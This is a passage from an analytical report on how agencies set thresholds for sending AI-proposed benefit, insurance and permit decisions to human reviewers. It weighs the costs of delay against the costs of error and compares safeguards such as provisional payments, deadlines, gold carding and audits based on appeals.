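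Review can make decisions less accurate. Yu and colleagues tested their rule on an AI system that predicts whether the Columbia River is warm enough to harm salmon. Without review, the system was right on 92.7 percent of days. Accuracy fell to 91.3 percent when simulated reviewers who were right 90 percent of the time decided the escalated days, and rose to 93.6 percent when the reviewers were right 95 percent of the time. Reviewers improve accuracy only if they are right more often than the AI system on the cases escalated to them.

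### Why grants and refusals need different thresholds

Now suppose the system proposes to refuse a claim. A wrong refusal can cost someone months of income, so let $C$ be $3,000. Holding the refusal while a person checks it costs the applicant little, since they would have no money in the meantime either way. Without a delay term, the gate should escalate any refusal with a risk of error above

$$\frac{20}{0.8 \times 3{,}000} \approx 0.8 \text{ percent.}$$

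A wrongly refused claimant still loses the 15 days a review takes, so the review saves $2,850 rather than $3,000. This changes the threshold only slightly, to 0.9 percent.

With a 15-day queue, the right threshold for a grant is about 30 times the one for a refusal. An agency that used 0.8 percent for both would make people with almost certainly valid claims wait. If it used 27 percent for both, it could issue a refusal without review that had a one-in-four chance of being wrong. The expected harm from that refusal is $750, most of which a $20 review would have prevented.

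When one kind of error does more harm than the other, the gate needs two thresholds, even if nobody minds waiting. In Yu and colleagues' example, missing a day of dangerously warm water is 100 times as bad as having to do a review, and a false alarm is three times as bad. They prove that with perfect reviewers, the best threshold for each kind of prediction is the loss from a review divided by the loss from that prediction being wrong. The gate should therefore escalate a prediction of safe water when its risk of error is above 1 percent, but a prediction of warm water only when the risk is above 33 percent.

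Medicare's pilot and California's law on insurers require a clinician to make or confirm every refusal. At a threshold of 0.8 percent, the formula recommends nearly the same thing. To exempt some refusals, an agency would have to show that the AI system gets at least 99.2 percent of those right.

Stopping an existing payment is a harder case. The agency usually keeps paying while it holds the decision, and if the decision to stop was right, that money goes to someone who no longer qualifies. At $40 a day for 15 days, the public could lose $600 on each correct decision, and counting the full $600 as harm would raise the threshold to 21 percent. But the agency can often recover some of the money, and a quick review would remove most of the loss without putting anyone's income at risk.

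### Sharing out a limited number of reviews

The formula applies to each case separately, but an agency that can review only 100 cases a day has to choose among them. Yu and colleagues prove that it should rank cases by how much harm each review is likely to prevent, not by how likely the AI system is to be wrong. Reviewing a refusal with a 3 percent risk of error prevents $72 of harm on average ($0.8 \times 0.03 \times 3{,}000$). Reviewing a grant with a 10 percent risk prevents only $48, before subtracting the harm from the wait.

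If the agency ranks cases this way, each additional review prevents no more harm than the one before, because the most valuable reviews come first. So doubling the number of reviewers usually prevents less than twice as much harm, and at some point another review costs more than the harm it prevents. In the river test, when missing a warm day cost only five times as much as a review, the gate did slightly worse than letting the AI system decide everything. When a miss cost ten times as much, the gate cut total costs by 19 percent.

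The proof assumes that reviewing one case doesn't change the value of reviewing another, which isn't true in a queue. At the agency with 100 reviews a day, a 96th escalated case adds about five days of waiting in total, nearly all of it for other applicants. If most of them have valid claims, the added wait costs them about $40 altogether. Adding that to the cost of the review raises the threshold for a grant from under 5 percent to about 13 percent, even though the escalated applicant waits only a couple of hours.

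### Thresholds that move with the queue

Wang and Rachev build this effect on other applicants into the rule. Written with the same letters, and assuming perfect reviewers as they do, the gate should escalate a case when

$$pC \ge c + \Delta V(q),$$

where $\Delta V(q)$ is the long-run cost of adding one more case to a queue that already holds $q$. They prove that this cost never falls as the queue grows, so the best threshold rises with the backlog. On a quiet day the gate can afford to escalate mildly doubtful cases, and on a busy day it should save the reviewers for the worst.

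When the AI system becomes less reliable, each automatic decision is riskier, which is a reason to escalate more cases. But more cases will also need a reviewer in the coming weeks, which is a reason to keep the queue short. Wang and Rachev prove that the escalation threshold should fall if the first effect is at least as large as the second. They think this is typical when an error does far more damage than a delay. That condition may not hold for benefit claims, where a month's delay can do as much harm as many errors.

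Wang and Rachev also simulated three gates. The average cost was 58 units for a gate with a fixed threshold, 27 for one that responded to the backlog, and 26 for one that responded to both the backlog and the system's reliability. The fixed gate had almost no queue and let 41 percent of severe errors through, which suggests that its threshold was too high, so the large gap is little evidence against fixed thresholds in general. The simulation's figures also conflict. Wang and Rachev give the reviewers' capacity as 7.5 tasks a minute, but five reviewers who each do 1.2 can finish only six.

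Their proof that some workloads defeat every policy doesn't depend on the simulation. It starts from a safety standard that fixes the highest risk the gate may let through. That standard determines the smallest number of cases that people must review, and this number goes up when the AI system gets worse. Suppose the standard requires 80 reviews a day in normal times and 200 when the system is unreliable, which it is one day in five. The average is

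$$0.8 \times 80 + 0.2 \times 200 = 104 \text{ reviews a day.}$$

An agency that can do 100 will either break the standard or have a queue that grows without end, however it adjusts the threshold. If the system were unreliable only one day in ten, the average would be 92 and the agency could cope, though the queue would still grow when the system was unreliable. Wang and Rachev suggest hiring more people or turning some work away. A benefits agency can't decently turn work away, but it could improve the AI system.

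Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, propose a rule that an agency could run with less information. They model a social media platform deciding which posts to remove. The gate counts how many posts of the same type are already waiting, uses that number as its estimate of the delay, and escalates a new post only if the harm of leaving it to the AI system exceeds that estimate. They prove that this works nearly as well as possible even when the number of posts and reviewers changes unpredictably. However, in their model the platform immediately keeps a post up or takes it down while it waits for review, whereas a claimant waiting for review usually gets nothing.

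A moving threshold also means that the same claim may wait for a human check on a quiet day and go straight through on a busy one. Applicants whose claims are granted without the check have little reason to object, but some of those refused would lose its protection because too many others applied that day. This is a good reason to keep the threshold for refusals fixed.

### Checking less because staff are short

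If a long queue justifies a higher threshold, an agency can justify fewer checks by employing too few reviewers. The wait $W$ depends on the agency's budget, although the formula treats it as fixed. With a 60-day queue, the agency should pay any claim that is less than 57 percent likely to be wrong, and a government that cut staff further could use the same arithmetic to defend an even higher threshold. The extra errors would not cause an outcry at first, because the people wrongly paid would be glad of the money, but some would later have to repay it.

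A busy team also has reason to check each case less carefully, and Bartolucci and Vivo point out that busy periods often bring the hardest cases. In a recession, for example, a benefits agency receives more claims, and more of them may come from people with several short jobs and confusing wage records.

Keeping the threshold low would only lengthen the queue, because the reviewers can't check any more cases. For an agency that can't hire this month, a higher threshold for grants usually does less harm.

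The agency can use the same formula to work out what the shortage of reviewers costs. Consider a grant with a 20 percent risk of error. An immediate review is well worth doing because it prevents $96 of harm for $20. If the review requires a 15-day wait, the wait does an expected $120 of harm, so paying without a check is the right decision. The shortage has then cost $76 on that case, which is the net benefit of an immediate review. Once the queue is short, a reviewer who checks ten such cases a day prevents $960 of harm for $200.

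An agency could calculate its threshold twice, once using its current wait and once using the wait it would have if fully staffed, and use the difference to argue for more reviewers. It could also cap the threshold however long the queue gets, as in Wang and Rachev's safety standard. A severe shortage of reviewers would then lengthen the queue, rather than only increasing unchecked payments.

### Learning from the cases that people check

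An agency learns whether a proposal was right mainly by having someone review it, and often only weeks later. If most grants that the AI system rates as low-risk pass the gate without review, the agency may never find out that the system underestimates their risk.

Suppose the system decides 85 percent of a certain kind of claim correctly, but the agency doesn't know that. The agency reviews the first five decisions and finds them all correct, which happens 44 percent of the time ($0.85^5$). If it concludes that such claims are safe and stops reviewing them, it gets no new evidence that could prove it wrong.

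Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, deal with this by setting the gate, at each level of confidence, with the lowest accuracy that is reasonably consistent with the reviews completed so far. Before any reviews are complete, this estimate is zero, so the gate escalates many cases unless the queue is already long. As results come in, the estimate rises and the gate lets more cases through. The researchers prove that the extra loss from learning this way is close to the lowest possible. A version that relied on average results from the start did worse, for the same reason as the agency in the example.

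Lykouris and Weng instead have the gate escalate some cases mainly to learn from the reviews. When it is unclear whether the AI system is handling a type of post correctly, the gate sends one post of that type to the front of the queue, and never has more than one such post waiting at a time. They show that the result of a review improves later decisions about similar cases, a benefit the threshold formula omits.

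In a benefits office, that raises an awkward question about who should wait so that the agency can learn. For grants, the agency can avoid this question by paying first and checking a sample afterwards, as Martin and colleagues suggest. Neither model includes this option, because both get their evidence only from cases that go through the review queue. Both also assume that reviewers are always right. Real reviewers make mistakes, so a real agency would learn more slowly than the models predict and would pick up some of those mistakes.

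### How far to trust the risk estimate

The threshold is only as reliable as the estimate of $p$. Saketos and colleagues asked small language models each question 20 times and used the share of answers that agreed as a measure of confidence. This measure worked fairly well on some math problems. On medical exam questions, however, one model was right only 79 percent of the time when all 20 answers agreed, and a smaller one only 68 percent. A gate that used the share as the probability of being right would have treated those answers as certain. Such a gate wasted 20 to 65 times as much as the best learning method in simulations on these questions. Stronger models will make fewer errors, but agreement among a model's answers still doesn't prove them right.

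Low thresholds are the hardest to apply. To let some refusals through at a threshold of 0.8 percent, the agency must distinguish a risk of 0.5 percent from one of 2 percent. It would need to check about 1,900 refusals to measure an error rate of 0.8 percent to within 0.4 percentage points. Yu and colleagues had this problem with the river. Their estimator ranked risky days slightly better than the AI system's own confidence did, yet using it cost 36 percent more. Near the 1 percent threshold, the estimator had to be accurate about rare errors after training on only about 100 of them.

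An agency might prefer a guarantee, such as a method that keeps the right answer among its candidates in 90 percent of cases and escalates to a person whenever it can't narrow them down to one. But a method can meet that target on average and still fail in the cases that matter most. Singh and colleagues tested such a method on 15 datasets in which the costly outcome, such as fraud or disease, was the rarer one. It kept the right answer in only 30.5 percent of the rare cases and made up for this by doing better on the common ones. When they set the 90 percent target separately for each outcome, the method met it but sent 38 percent of all cases to a person. A more cautious version sent 72 percent. At those rates, an agency that receives 1,000 applications a day and can review 100 would have 380 or 720 to review.

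An AI system may also be used on cases unlike any in its training data. Yu and colleagues moved their system to ten other river stations, where its error rate ranged from 34 to 83 percent. A safeguard for unfamiliar data flagged every day's data for review. Reviewing everything had the lowest cost at eight of the ten stations, but only because the simulated reviewers made no mistakes and had unlimited time. An agency that takes over an AI system from another state should expect to review nearly everything at first, and should either hire enough reviewers or start with few applicants.

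### Putting a price on a day of waiting

Research on waiting gives only partial values for $d$. Autor and colleagues estimate that a month's wait lowers later earnings by $126 a year, or about $4 per day of waiting for each year the effect lasts. That figure leaves out hunger, worry and illness during the wait.

British officials value a year of life in full health at £70,000 in 2020–21 prices, or about £190 a day, according to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *How should government choose between different life saving policy options* (2025). If going hungry and worrying about eviction lowered someone's quality of life by a tenth, the cost would be about £19 a day.

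The tenth is the least reliable figure in this calculation. The committee notes that such ratings often come from surveys or models rather than from the preferences of the people concerned. The measure can also undervalue treatment for disabled and older people, who may never return to full health however quickly they get help. This is a serious flaw for a gate on disability claims or medical authorizations, because a low value for a day of better health would justify making those same people wait longer. Lost dignity or independence is even harder to quantify.

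An agency can often avoid the dispute by asking how large $d$ would have to be to change the decision. The UK government's *The Green Book* (2026), its guide to weighing up policies, calls this a switching value. For a grant with a 10 percent risk of error and a 15-day wait, the figures above give

$$d = \frac{0.8 \times 0.1 \times 600 - 20}{0.9 \times 15} \approx \$2.$$

If a day without the money costs a valid claimant more than about $2, the agency should pay at once. People can agree on that even if they disagree about whether the true figure is $10 or $100. At a 40 percent risk of error, the switching value is about $19 a day, so choosing between $10 and $100 changes the decision. The agency then has to choose a figure and defend it. Leaving the wait out of the calculation sets its cost at zero, which is harder to defend than almost any other figure.

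The harm of a wrong payment is also open to dispute. If $600 goes to someone who doesn't qualify, the public loses what the recipient gains, so an economist might count much of the payment as a transfer instead of a loss. Counting half of it as harm would raise the threshold with a 15-day wait from 27 to 44 percent. Taxpayers may reasonably object that a thief's gain should not count at all, and widespread fraud can destroy support for a program. That objection is weaker when a family just over the income limit makes an honest mistake.

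### Whether harm to the poorest should count for more

Losing $10 hurts a poor person more than a rich one. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) argues that analysts should give more weight to a dollar gained or lost by a poor person, so that the same change in wellbeing counts equally for everyone.

US regulators briefly had official permission to do this. As Febrizio, Hay and Xie (2025) explain in *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, guidance from November 2023 let agencies weight costs and benefits by income, provided they also showed the unweighted results. It recommended an elasticity of 1.4, which means that a dollar lost by someone with half the reference income counts as

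$$2^{1.4} \approx 2.6 \text{ dollars.}$$

The guidance covered new regulations, not individual claims, but applying the same weight would raise a delay cost of $10 a day to $26. The threshold for a grant after a 15-day wait would then rise from 27 to 47 percent. The Office of Management and Budget withdrew the guidance in February 2025 and returned to the 2003 version. In Britain, by contrast, the 2026 *Green Book* more strongly encourages using such weights where they are relevant, a change that Civil Service World's *Shorter, better, fairer, stronger* welcomes.

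The formula fails for the very poor, since it would give a person with no income an infinite weight. Analysts therefore set cutoffs beyond which the weight stops changing, and the Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2025) admits that its cutoffs are arbitrary. Fraas, Graham and colleagues (2025) also discuss the modeling and data problems that weighting raises in *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation*. A benefits agency has better data than most regulators because applicants must report their incomes, though the doubtful cases are often those where the reported income may be wrong.

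In a program for people with almost no money, nearly every applicant would get a high weight, so weighting would do little to rank them. It would mainly raise the threshold for the whole program and make it harder to justify holding welfare claims for as long as applications from property developers. An agency that rejects formal weights can get some of the same effect by choosing a value of $d$ that reflects what its applicants go without.

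### Rare and catastrophic errors

Some errors are so harmful that the gate should escalate every case in which they could happen, even if people have to wait. Suppose a wrong permit would destroy a wetland worth $10 million. The formula gives a threshold of 1 in 400,000 with no wait, and about 1 in 47,000 with a 15-day wait at $10 a day. Nobody can estimate risks that small. Even if an agency had checked 10,000 similar permits and found no such error, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 3,300. The sensible policy is to review every permit of that kind, whatever its estimated risk.

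Some people would go further and forbid the AI system to make such decisions alone, even when the expected benefits outweigh the expected harms. *SARC* supports this with a short proof that no finite penalty can always deter a system from a forbidden act, because the act will look worthwhile if disaster is unlikely enough. A strict rule is also easier to enforce than a penalty that someone can revise whenever the queue gets long.

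Waiting can also be catastrophic, as when a decision concerns urgent treatment. If each day of delay in treatment caused $5,000 of harm, the threshold would rise from about 1 in 47,000 in the wetland example to nearly 1 in 100. A strict gate on such decisions makes sense only if a qualified person can review the case within hours, so the agency has to pay for reviewers who are idle much of the time.

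The formula is weakest when one mistake affects many people at once, because it treats errors as independent. Robodebt, for example, applied the same faulty averaging to hundreds of thousands of people. For this kind of error, the strictest review should apply to changes to the system. Independent experts could have spent three months examining the averaging method before the government used it without delaying any claimant's payment.

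## Protecting people while a case waits

Even with a well-set threshold, some people with valid claims will have to wait for a reviewer. An agency can make the wait less harmful, for instance by paying people in the meantime or changing who waits longest. Governments and insurers have tried several such designs in ordinary casework, and their results show how each can fail. None of these results comes from a system that holds AI decisions for review.

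### Paying before the decision

A provisional payment gives applicants money while the agency is still checking their claims. Let $b$ be the amount paid per day and $r$ the share of a wrong payment that the agency gets back. As in the threshold formula, $p$ is the chance that the claim is invalid and $d$ the harm a day of waiting does to someone with a valid one. Paying provisionally does more good than harm when

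$$(1-p)\,d > p\,b\,(1-r).$$

The length of the wait doesn't affect the decision, because the harm from waiting and the money lost on invalid claims both grow in proportion to it. Suppose waiting does $10 of harm a day to someone with a valid claim, and the payment is $40 a day. If the agency recovers none of the money it pays on invalid claims, it should pay anyone whose claim has less than a 20 percent chance of being invalid. If it recovers half, the limit rises to 33 percent. This calculation leaves out the harm that repayment does to people with little money.

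Supplemental Security Income, a large American program, supports people with little money who are disabled, blind or elderly. An applicant who very probably meets the disability test can get up to six months of payments before the decision. Under the Social Security Administration's rule, *Presumptive Disability and Blindness*, applicants later found not to be disabled keep the money, so the public bears most of the loss from mistaken payments.

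Between fiscal years 2010 and 2014, the Social Security Administration (SSA) made early payments on 422,178 disability claims and later refused 10.2 percent of those claims, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Medical Denial Rates for Presumptive Disability Determinations* (2015). It could not recover $67.7 million, or about $180 for each claim that succeeded. Assuming each day of waiting does $10 of harm to a successful applicant, the payments were worth that loss if they arrived on average at least 18 days before regular benefits would have. But officials marked 913,942 claims for early payment, and more than half of these received a final decision before any money went out. Some of those decisions may have been quick, but early payments can also be slow to go out.

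The agency could have lost less money by choosing more carefully which claims to pay early. State offices, which made most of these early findings, later refused 8.5 percent of those claims on medical grounds. The refusal rate was 24 percent for asthma and 80 percent for drug dependence. An agency that holds AI decisions for review could likewise limit provisional payments to the kinds of claim that reviewers usually approve.

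### When the claimant has to repay

New claimants of Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for working-age people on low incomes, wait about five weeks for their first payment because a month of their income is assessed first. They can take an advance, but it is an interest-free loan that they have to repay. In 2024–25, 44 percent did not take one, according to IFS's *Universal credit review* (2026). Some had not heard of advances and others were afraid of debt, and some of these people fell behind on bills or borrowed elsewhere. IFS doubts that so many people were better off without a free loan, and suggests paying the advance automatically unless the claimant opts out.

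The fear of debt is understandable. In May 2026, 32 percent of households on Universal Credit were repaying an advance, at an average of £35 a month, according to the Department for Work and Pensions' *Universal Credit deductions statistics June 2025 to May 2026* (2026). That is nearly 9 percent of the basic rate for a single person, which is about £400 a month. In *Fixing universal credit for families* (2026), CPAG, which campaigns against child poverty, still calls the five-week wait a major cause of debt and food bank use, and wants the government to abolish it.

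In April 2025 the government lowered the usual limit on deductions from 25 to 15 percent of the basic rate. Public Sector Executive reported that this would leave 1.2 million households with an average of £420 more a year. They still owe the money but have longer to repay it.

Rotterdam's provisional payments reduced later income less than Universal Credit loans do, because the city could deduct them from the back pay it owed successful applicants. Universal Credit has no such back pay, so claimants repay the loan out of money for later months. Vethaak and colleagues note, however, that applicants whom Rotterdam refused ended up in debt. The city also offered people who could not buy food a loan of up to a few hundred euros within two days. A small loan covers less of the loss but leaves a smaller debt if the claim fails.

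California began a similar scheme for unemployment benefits after a lawsuit. The state agency used to stop payments whenever a claim looked suspicious, and in late June 2021 about 120,000 people had been waiting more than 21 days for an answer, according to KTVU's *California EDD can't freeze unemployment checks, must 'pay now' during eligibility investigations*. Since July 2021, the agency has paid people conditionally if it can't settle their eligibility within two weeks. The scheme covers only people who have already received at least one payment, so the woman with two employers, who was making a new claim, would not have qualified.

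Californians who receive conditional payments and turn out to be ineligible may have to pay the money back. If there was no fraud, California EDD says it takes 25 percent of their later weekly benefits and can also take tax refunds. It can waive the debt for people in hardship who were not at fault. ABC10 reported that claimants can decline conditional payments only if they stop claiming benefits, so someone who fears the debt has no good way to avoid it.

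Claimants can end up with large debts when an agency checks claims long after paying them. California later asked people who had received pandemic benefits to prove that they had been working or were about to start. Those who could not might owe more than $32,000, according to *Researchers worry low income Californians may have trouble repaying unemployment benefits* in Comstock's. LAist reported that a former federal prosecutor whom the state had hired to investigate fraud doubted the effort would recover much of the roughly $20 billion lost to fraud. An honest claimant who has lost the paperwork is easier to bill than a thief who used a stolen identity.

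The terms of repayment can also change after someone has accepted the money. In March 2025 the US Social Security Administration announced that it would withhold the entire monthly benefit to recover new overpayments in its retirement and disability insurance programs. Weeks later it lowered the rate to 50 percent for most of them, according to the Empire Justice Center. An agency that wants people to trust provisional payments should commit to repayment terms before it pays.

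### Covering care before eligibility is certain

Back pay can make up for a late cash benefit, but not for care a disabled person has already missed, such as help with washing. Medicaid therefore lets states use presumptive eligibility, which is temporary coverage based mainly on what applicants say about themselves. It typically lasts up to 60 days while officials check the full application. If officials deny the application, the doctor or care agency keeps its payment and the state does not have to repay the federal share, according to MACPAC's *Timely Access to Home- and Community-Based Services* (2025).

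Estimates of how often these early decisions turn out wrong vary widely. By late 2023, officials in a Michigan home-care pilot had approved 116 of 138 people and refused seven. In two Washington State programs, 24 percent of people who entered this way in late 2023 were later found ineligible, and another 30 percent were still waiting. Washington's count of ineligible people included some who had died, withdrawn or not finished the application, so those early decisions may not have been mistakes.

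Hospitals can also grant temporary coverage, and the Foundation for Government Accountability's *Hospital Presumptive Eligibility Results in Massive Medicaid Fraud, New Study Shows* claims that their record is far worse. It reports that only 30 percent of the people whom hospitals presumed eligible in 2018 were later confirmed eligible. The foundation campaigns against the policy, and the other 70 percent includes both ineligible people and people who never completed an application, which is not in itself fraud. Still, hospitals have a reason to be generous because they get paid when a patient has coverage.

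A state can limit mistaken early approvals by holding hospitals to a standard. NC Medicaid's *Presumptive Eligibility for Hospitals* (2018) requires that 95 percent of the people a hospital approves submit a full application, and that 95 percent of those applications succeed. If a hospital just meets both targets, about 90 percent of the people it approves early are later found eligible.

People with temporary coverage may also still have to wait for care. Medicaid can't pay for home care until the patient has a written care plan, even if the patient is presumed eligible. Since 2000, states have been able to start with a short provisional plan, but MACPAC found that they rarely do, because many don't know about the option or lack the staff to use it.

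### Granting automatically and reviewing only refusals

An agency can spare most people the wait by letting the system's approvals take effect at once and sending only its refusals to staff, as Scotland does for certain benefits. The agency still needs enough reviewers to keep up with the refusals. If the AI system at a hypothetical agency proposed to refuse 200 of 1,000 daily applications, reviewers who can clear 100 cases a day would fall behind by 100 cases a day.

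States use this approach on a large scale when they renew Medicaid coverage. They must first check wage records and other data they already have, and if these show that a person still qualifies, coverage continues without a form. States can also decide new applications quickly when data show whether the applicant qualifies. MACPAC reports that 44 percent of Medicaid decisions based on taxable income were made within 24 hours, though that figure includes refusals and does not show how many decisions were automatic. Applications based on age or disability, for which states often have to check the applicant's assets, take one to two months in most states.

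In 2023, automatic Medicaid renewal went wrong in about 30 states because systems checked whole families together instead of each person. If the data could not confirm a parent's eligibility, the state sent the family a form and could cut off the children too if nobody returned it, even though children qualify at higher incomes. The federal Medicaid agency said that September that nearly half a million people would get their coverage back. A rule that sends refusals to staff would have missed many of these cases, because coverage ended over an unreturned form rather than a refusal. The rule should therefore cover every way a person can lose a benefit, including by not responding.

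As part of a June 2025 pledge, health insurers plan to answer electronic requests for approval in real time by 2027, though eight of the companies declined that commitment, according to AcademyHealth. If only approvals are immediate, patients whose requests go to a clinician will still wait.

### Deadlines and quick refusals

Since January 2026, Medicare Advantage plans and the private plans that run much of Medicaid have had to decide urgent authorization requests within 72 hours and others within seven days. Regulators have proposed extending the limits to drugs. As of August 2026, nobody had published an evaluation of the limits.

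AcademyHealth objects that a plan can comply by refusing in 72 hours what it used to refuse in two weeks. A reviewer who still lacks a document near the deadline can refuse the request on time, and the plan's record will look better than if the reviewer had waited a day for the document. Some refusals are already wrong. In 2022, federal auditors found that 13 percent of the Medicare Advantage refusals they examined were for care that met Medicare's rules.

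Suppose a deadline makes a health plan decide 1,000 requests two days sooner but causes 20 more wrong refusals. The plan can report 2,000 fewer days of waiting. Patients or their doctors appeal only 11.5 percent of refusals, so perhaps two of those 20 will be reviewed again, and the other 18 patients may never get the treatment. A regulator could count this harm by treating a refusal that the plan later reverses as a late approval and measuring the wait from the original request.

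Deadlines are also weak if officials can extend them, as Rotterdam's caseworkers could when information was missing. The official who decides whether a file is complete also benefits from the extra time. Many of Rotterdam's extensions were probably justified, though, since officials can't judge a claim without bank statements.

### Approval when the deadline passes

Some laws enforce deadlines by treating an application as approved if it isn't answered in time. The EU's 2006 Services Directive does this for many business authorizations, though countries can make exceptions to protect the public interest or other people's rights. California and Minnesota have similar rules for certain land-use permits, so a builder who gets no answer by the deadline can, in principle, start work.

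An office that is about to miss such a deadline can avoid a default approval by refusing the application. It can also declare the file incomplete, since the European period begins only once the applicant has submitted all the documents. Minnesota lets officials extend the 60-day limit by another 60 days if they notify the applicant in time. Solid measurements of how often offices use these options to avoid a default approval are hard to find, so it is unclear how much time the rules save. The rules probably work best where the office must list everything missing at once and can't ask for more later.

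Default approval is also a crude way to relieve an overloaded queue, because it ignores risk. In the earlier example, the invented agency's gate escalated 120 cases a day, but reviewers could check only 100. Of the 120, 95 had a 20 percent risk of error and 25 had a risk of about 9 percent. If the 20 unchecked cases are a typical mix and are approved when their deadline passes, about 3.5 of them will be wrong. If the agency instead approved 20 of the low-risk cases on the first day, about 1.8 would be wrong, and no one in those cases would have to wait for the deadline. The rule is therefore more useful as a penalty for neglect than as a substitute for a sensible threshold.

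### Exempting applicants with a good record

A 2021 Texas law exempts doctors from prior authorization for a service if an insurer approved at least 90 percent of their recent requests for it. Supporters call this gold carding. *Texas’ “Goldcarding” law* (Bowden, 2023) reported that only 3 percent of doctors and other providers received an exemption in the first round, according to a survey by the state insurance regulator. That figure dates from January 2023, a few months after the first exemptions were due, although AcademyHealth gives it as the share after three years. The share seems to have changed little since then. The Texas Medical Association's *2025 Legislative Wrap-Up* (2025) reported that under 4 percent of doctors qualified.

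The main obstacle was too few requests rather than poor records. Insurers had to assess only providers who had sent at least five requests for the same service within six months, and just 4 percent had done so for any service. Of those, 74 percent passed. Insurers required authorization for 3,000 distinct services, and each counted only the requests it received, so even a doctor who sends 40 requests a week, or about 1,000 in six months, may not send five for the same service to the same insurer. Requests for patients on Medicare, Medicaid or many employers' plans did not count.

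Texas changed the rules in September 2025. Insurers must now consider 12 months of requests across all the plans that they and their affiliates run, according to the Texas Department of Insurance's *FAQ on preauthorization exemptions*. Doctors can also appeal to an independent reviewer if they don't get an exemption. These changes address the shortage of requests, but the exemption still doesn't apply to patients on Medicare, Medicaid or employers' self-funded plans. Insurers will have to report figures each year, which should show whether more doctors qualify.

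Small samples also make it easy to lose an exemption by chance. Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Texas checks at least five random claims and renews the exemption if at least 90 percent were medically necessary (*2026 Prior Authorization Exemption Renewal Results Now Available*, 2026). With five claims, all five must pass. A doctor whose treatment is medically necessary 95 percent of the time would fail that test 23 percent of the time ($1-0.95^5$). With 20 claims, the most that the 2021 law allowed, the chance of failing would be about 8 percent.

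No study has measured how gold carding affects spending or patients' health. It could work well for building contractors, who apply often and have a track record. It offers little to someone claiming unemployment benefit for the first time, except indirectly if it frees reviewers for other cases.

### Taking the most urgent cases first

First come, first served treats everyone alike, which seems fair, but a day of waiting may cost one applicant much more than another. To keep the total harm as low as possible, reviewers should rank cases by

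$$\frac{d_i}{s_i},$$

where $d_i$ is the harm that each further day does to applicant $i$ and $s_i$ is the time the review takes. A ten-minute file with a delay cost of $10 a day goes ahead of an hour-long file that costs $40 a day, because in that hour reviewers could release six people from the queue at a combined saving of $60 a day.

Taking urgent cases first doesn't add reviewers, so other people wait longer. At the invented agency, 1,200 files are waiting after 60 days of escalating 120 cases a day. Suppose that 24 of each day's cases are urgent, and that each day of delay costs an applicant $50 in an urgent case and $10 in any other. Under first come, first served, a new case waits about 12 working days, and the wait does about $26,000 of harm to each day's applicants. If reviewers had always taken urgent cases first, those cases would hardly wait, the others would wait almost 16 days,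 and the harm would fall to about $15,000.

If the urgent category grew to 100 cases a day, reviewers would never open another ordinary file. Many of those files would become urgent as people ran out of savings, so an agency should raise a case's priority as it ages or reserve some reviews for the oldest files. Complicated cases also fall behind, because the formula ranks quick ones higher.

Reviewers also have to know which cases are urgent. The US Social Security Administration gives priority to disability applicants such as those who are terminally ill, homeless or in dire need. An audit of 180 applications that appeared to meet its criteria found that the agency had identified and processed 96 percent of the priority cases, Government Executive (2024) reported. The agency's monitoring missed a few, which waited longer. That is a good record, but auditors could only check for urgency that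 appeared in the file, and an applicant who doesn't mention that they are about to lose their home will wait with everyone else.

### Which design fits which decision

These designs depend on different conditions, mainly whether the agency can undo a wrong decision, recover wrongly paid money and keep fraud low.

| Design | Conditions it needs | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Provisional payment | Claims that are probably valid, little identity fraud, and either public money to absorb losses or gentle repayment | Debt for people who can't repay |
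| Presumptive eligibility | Care that can't wait, and checks on whoever grants the coverage | Care that ends suddenly after a refusal |
| Automatic grants | Errors that officials can find and undo, and low fraud | People who lose a benefit without a formal refusal |
| Deadlines | Enough reviewers, and a count of wrong refusals | Fast refusals |
| Approval by default | Decisions that do little harm if wrong, or that an inspector can correct | Risky cases that pass unread |
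| Exemption for a good record | Applicants who apply often, and random checks afterwards | Too few requests to qualify |
| Priority by urgency | Reliable information about need | Ordinary cases that never reach a reviewer |

A permit to fill a wetland doesn't meet the first condition, so it isn't suited to automatic grants or default approval, but ordering cases by urgency might still work. Automatic approval suits rooftop solar panels much better, as SolarAPP+ showed, because an inspector visits afterwards. In health care, payers can rarely undo a treatment, but they can often recover the money from a hospital or doctor without billing the patient.

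The best protection for the woman with two employers would probably have been a provisional payment from the first week. If her claim had a 26 percent risk of error, and a day of waiting cost her $10 against a benefit of $40, the payment would be worthwhile as long as the agency could expect to recover at least 29 percent of the money it wrongly paid on such claims. That recovery rate is plausible for real people who will earn wages again, but not for thieves using stolen names. The agency should therefore confirm her identity before it pays, and can resolve the question about her wages later.

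## Auditing a gate for the delay it causes

An audit that checks only final decisions would miss the three-week wait of the woman with two employers and so count her claim as a success.

When a gate holds a case, nobody sees what would have happened without the hold. A reviewer's verdict provides only part of that information. Reviewers make mistakes, some applicants withdraw before a decision, and a case that the gate stops outright may never reach a reviewer. Even a perfect verdict shows only whether the AI system's proposal was right, not whether the applicant would have kept her home if the money had come in the first week. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem, because earlier decisions about which cases to let through determine which outcomes anyone can observe.

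### What appeals measure

Auditors can use appeals to find some wrongly blocked cases. The best figures come from Medicare Advantage, though these cover insurers' ordinary reviews, not gates on AI. Plans refused 4.1 million requests in whole or in part in 2024, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of these refusals, and the plans at least partly overturned 80.7 percent of those appealed.

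The four-in-five overturn rate covers only the 11.5 percent of refusals that were appealed. Plans overturned about 9 percent of all refusals ($0.115 \times 0.807$) and upheld about 2 percent on appeal. Nobody reviewed the rest. That puts the share of wrong refusals between 9 percent, if all the unreviewed ones were right, and 98 percent, if none were. The true figure is probably much closer to 9, because patients who appeal tend to have stronger cases, as AcademyHealth points out. Even 9 percent may be too high. Some requests succeed on appeal because the doctor adds a missing document, so the plan may have been right to refuse based on the information it had.

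The overturn rate also depends on how appeals work. In traditional Medicare, 28.7 percent of appeals succeeded in 2022. Among large insurers in 2025, the rate was 67 percent in Medicare Advantage but 47 percent in Medicaid plans, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). When a Medicare Advantage plan upholds a refusal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, which gives the plan a reason to review the appeal more carefully. A high overturn rate can therefore result from careful review of appeals, not just from careless initial reviews.

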